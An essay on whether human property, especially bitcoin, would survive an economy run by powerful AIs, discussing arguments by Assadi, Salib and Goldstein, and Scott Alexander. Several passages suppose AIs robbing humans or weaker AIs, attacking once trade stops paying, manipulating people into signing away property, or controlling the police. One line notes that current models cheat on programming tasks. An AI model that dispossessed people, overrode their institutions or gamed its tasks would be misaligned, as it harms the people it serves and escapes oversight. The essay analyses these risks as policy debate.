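In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi asks why the other 49 US states don't take everything in Alaska, which is worth about a trillion dollars. They could change the constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would then fear being next and would stop working and investing. He told AXRP that after the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories in Russia, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war then, so those figures overstate the effect of the confiscations.

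He imagines a future in which many kinds of AIs have earned wages and saved money alongside people for decades. If the strongest AIs robbed the humans, the weaker AIs would wonder whether they would be robbed next.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that Alaskans do useful work, while people in this future may do none, so AIs could agree to rob only those who contribute nothing. Assadi replied that newer models will eventually make every AI obsolete, and an AI that expects to live on its savings won't want a rule that lets others rob those who contribute nothing. Filan then imagined AIs that never become obsolete and could rob weaker AIs, using the stolen computers to run more copies of themselves. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could deter this by threatening to destroy the computers, but the threat works only if they are able and willing to carry it out.

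Filan pointed out that people kill pigs, which are weaker than they are, without worrying that AIs will follow the example. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about their successors, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. He also thinks people don't trade with animals mainly because animals can't understand an offer. A man selling ice cream on a beach can make a sale even if he doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure, and Amazon doesn't take his cart.

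But Amazon also obeys a state much stronger than itself. Assadi's argument has to hold without such a state, since nobody may be able to police the strongest AIs. He accepts that the argument fails if one AI quickly becomes able to do everything by itself, and he puts the chance of rapid self-improvement that could cause this at 5 to 10 per cent. He estimates a 5 to 10 per cent risk of human extinction or something comparable even if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

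Bitcoin gives this argument some support. AIs can already own it on the same terms as people, without a legislature granting them the right, and an AI with a large holding would want the network to survive. But Assadi's argument relies on AIs fearing for their own property. If secret keys made an AI's savings completely safe, the AI would have less to fear from a world in which the strong rob the weak, and might be more willing to take Alice's farm. It would still have some reason to hold back, because its coins would buy less if everyone stopped producing.

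Fines have a similar problem. *Beyond Control* argues that an AI with property has something to lose, so courts can deter it. A court can take a fine from an AI's bank account or have a stablecoin issuer freeze its tokens. But an AI that holds bitcoin under a key nobody else knows can refuse to pay.

### Trading instead of fighting

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a similar proposal but argue for it differently. They argue that present law puts people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace to conflict. They want AIs to be able to make contracts, hold property and sue, so that people and AIs can make many small trades that benefit both.

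Repeated trade can give an AI a reason not to attack. Suppose trade with people is worth 10 a year to an AI, while an attack would bring it 60 once and end the trade. If the AI expects trade to last more than six years, it gains more by trading. But if people have nothing left to sell, the value of trade falls towards zero, and even a small gain makes an attack worthwhile.

Assadi says his version doesn't need AIs to want human labour, because people could live entirely on rent and dividends. That makes it apply more widely but also makes it more fragile. An AI that pays Alice rent gets only the use of land it could take, so its only reason not to take the land is what other AIs would conclude from the theft.

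Smart contracts could help with the small trades. Alice and an AI could both put coins into a contract that pays when one of them delivers a digital file matching an agreed hash, so neither would need a court. But for a delivery of wheat, somebody still has to report whether the wheat arrived.

### Rules that leave people out

The essay *On Owning Galaxies* argues that AIs would have no reason to include humans in their system of property. It responds to people who expect shares in AI companies to be worth moons and galaxies one day. The essay treats property rights as entries in government databases, which last only while someone with enough power enforces them. It argues that several AIs might respect each other's property because they would lose more by going to war, but that humans would not be part of the agreement. An AI could also get humans to legally sign away everything they own.

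Bitcoin's ledger doesn't belong to a government and could outlast one. But AIs could leave the ledger intact and still refuse to sell anything to people who hold bitcoin.

The essay's historical example is the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, who lost their gold because they had weaker weapons. Assadi notes that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility because that made Mexico easier to govern, and that some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. He is right that conquerors rarely take everything. But the people in his examples kept their wealth because they were useful to the new rulers, and an ordinary saver like Alice would have little to offer.

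Assadi considers Tasmania the closest case to total dispossession. British settlers and the islanders had never shared a system of property, and the gap in technology was enormous. He hopes a slow transition would prevent a repeat, because AIs would develop within human institutions. This argument is the best reply to the essay, but it depends on AI progress being slow enough for those institutions to keep up.

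One commenter, the blogger Scott Alexander, argued that property could survive, as one possibility among many. Companies train their models to follow a written specification that includes obeying the law. If that training keeps working as models improve, the new economy could grow out of the old one without anyone abolishing money. Others replied that current models still cheat on programming tasks, so they haven't absorbed the rules they already have.

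A different commenter imagined that a small group controlling an obedient superintelligence might divide the universe among themselves and build later AIs to guard the boundaries, perhaps using company shares to decide who gets what. The writer Tomas Bjartur asked why people who had just cheated the rest of humanity would be so careful about their stockholders. Even the commenter who proposed the scenario gave a probability of more than 90 per cent to outcomes in which the AI doesn't care about property.

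This scenario is even worse for Alice than for a shareholder, who at least has a connection to the company that built the AI. The people dividing things up would owe a bitcoin owner nothing. *Dos Capital* doubts that private property would last indefinitely even on Earth, and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who calls its survival a "huge, bizarre, and unflagged presumption".

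### Losing ground without a theft

People could also keep their property and still have little control. Some people in online debates about AI compare such owners to the European landowners of the Industrial Revolution. Those families began with most of the capital and much of the political power, but within two centuries many were minor figures, even in countries where nobody took their land.

Landowners fell behind mainly because the new wealth came from factories and railways, and much of it went to the people who built them. Landowners could have invested more widely, but they couldn't easily buy shares in businesses that didn't exist yet. Those who did invest often depended on managers who understood the business much better than they did. If AIs found and run the new companies, human investors will have the same problems, but worse.

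If the original owners lose 1 per cent of their remaining share to newcomers in each round of investment, they have half of their initial share left after 69 rounds and 13 per cent after 200.

The best reply is that 13 per cent of a much larger economy may be plenty. If the economy had grown a hundredfold by then, those owners would be 13 times as rich as at the start. They would have lost their power to shape events, but most people have little such power now.

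Bitcoin is badly suited to this kind of future. Unlike a share in a company, which can grow with the company's profits, a bitcoin pays no dividend and produces nothing. Its owner benefits from growth only if other people put more of their wealth into bitcoin. Otherwise, Alice's coins would make up a shrinking share of total wealth as the economy grew, even if secure keys kept all of them safe.

### If capital matters more than ever

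Some writers expect ownership to become more important. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* responds to an essay on the blog No Set Gauge arguing that once AI does all the work, nobody can get rich by working or founding a company. Everyone would have equally good AI advisers and earn about the same return, so whoever was rich or poor when the change came would stay that way. Money would also buy results more directly, since an investor could run a thousand copies of a brilliant AI researcher instead of finding and persuading a human one.

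The capital in this argument includes data centres, factories and the money that can buy them. Bitcoin counts as capital only as long as somebody will sell those things for it, so the argument is a stronger reason to exchange coins for productive assets before the change than to keep them.

In reply to the essay's main claim, Alexander argues that governments may step in. Voters who tolerate great fortunes today, while investment drives growth, might tax them heavily once the owners are "immortal unemployed plutocrats". He considers this fairly likely. An owner might hide bitcoin from such a tax more easily than land, but would then have to spend it without anyone noticing.

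He also lists other ways the prediction could fail. AI might kill everyone, a benevolent AI might even out fortunes over a generation, or goods might become so plentiful that wealth hardly mattered. A secure key would make no difference in any of these cases.

### Shares, land and computers

Other assets can also lose their value without a theft, but some of them are useful even if nobody will trade.

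| Asset | What it gives the owner without a sale | Who has to honour the claim | How it could fail without a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | Nothing | Any seller | Sellers switch to other money |
| Shares in an AI company | Nothing, unless the company pays a dividend | The company's managers and the courts | Managers issue new shares or stop paying owners |
| Land | Food, shelter and room for solar panels | Whoever controls the police | Taxes rise beyond what the owner can pay |
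| Computers at home | Computing, including a private AI | The electricity supplier, if the owner has no solar panels | Newer machines do the same work for far less |

Bitcoin is hard to take because it is only an entry in a ledger, but for the same reason Alice can use it only if someone else accepts it. If shops stopped taking bitcoin, she could still live for a long time on a farm with a well, unless a dominant AI evicted her.

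If Alice exchanges coins for a farm, her key no longer protects that wealth, and she again depends on someone with force to protect it. According to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), a minimal government has to enforce contracts, protect property and defend people against outsiders. Bitcoin's network does a small part of this by recording, without a court, who can spend which coins, but it can't keep anyone off Alice's land.

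Spreading her wealth across several of these assets would help if only some of them failed. It would help much less against an AI that controlled the police, because that AI could take the land and computers, tell the company's managers what to do, and stop sellers from accepting bitcoin.

### When AIs issue their own money

AIs that traded mainly with each other would need money, but they might not choose Bitcoin. Its blocks fit about 9,000 of the simplest payments every ten minutes, or 15 a second. A million AIs that each made one payment a second would need nearly 70,000 times that capacity. Separate networks built on top of Bitcoin could carry some of those payments, but AIs could also design their own currency for the purpose. Alexander worries that superintelligences would do that, leaving people with obsolete coins.

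AIs would have a second reason to start a new currency. People and their companies own nearly all bitcoin. If AIs needed a trillion dollars' worth of money, they would have to give those owners a trillion dollars' worth of goods to get it in bitcoin. They could instead create their own currency for almost nothing and share it out among themselves.

Still, AIs might not trust each other to issue money, because whoever controlled the new currency could create extra units or block a rival's payments. Bitcoin's rules are hard to change, which could make it an acceptable compromise for AIs with conflicting goals. AIs that already owned a lot of it would also have a reason to keep it in use. Alexander also points out that Bitcoin has stayed ahead of technically better rivals, perhaps because people value an established system. But its users have been humans, who find switching difficult, whereas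 AIs might be able to switch in an afternoon.

If they did, Alice could try to exchange her bitcoin for the new money. She would need someone who had the new money and wanted bitcoin, perhaps an AI that still traded with people. Otherwise, she would have to sell something else that AIs wanted and were willing to pay for, such as land or electricity.
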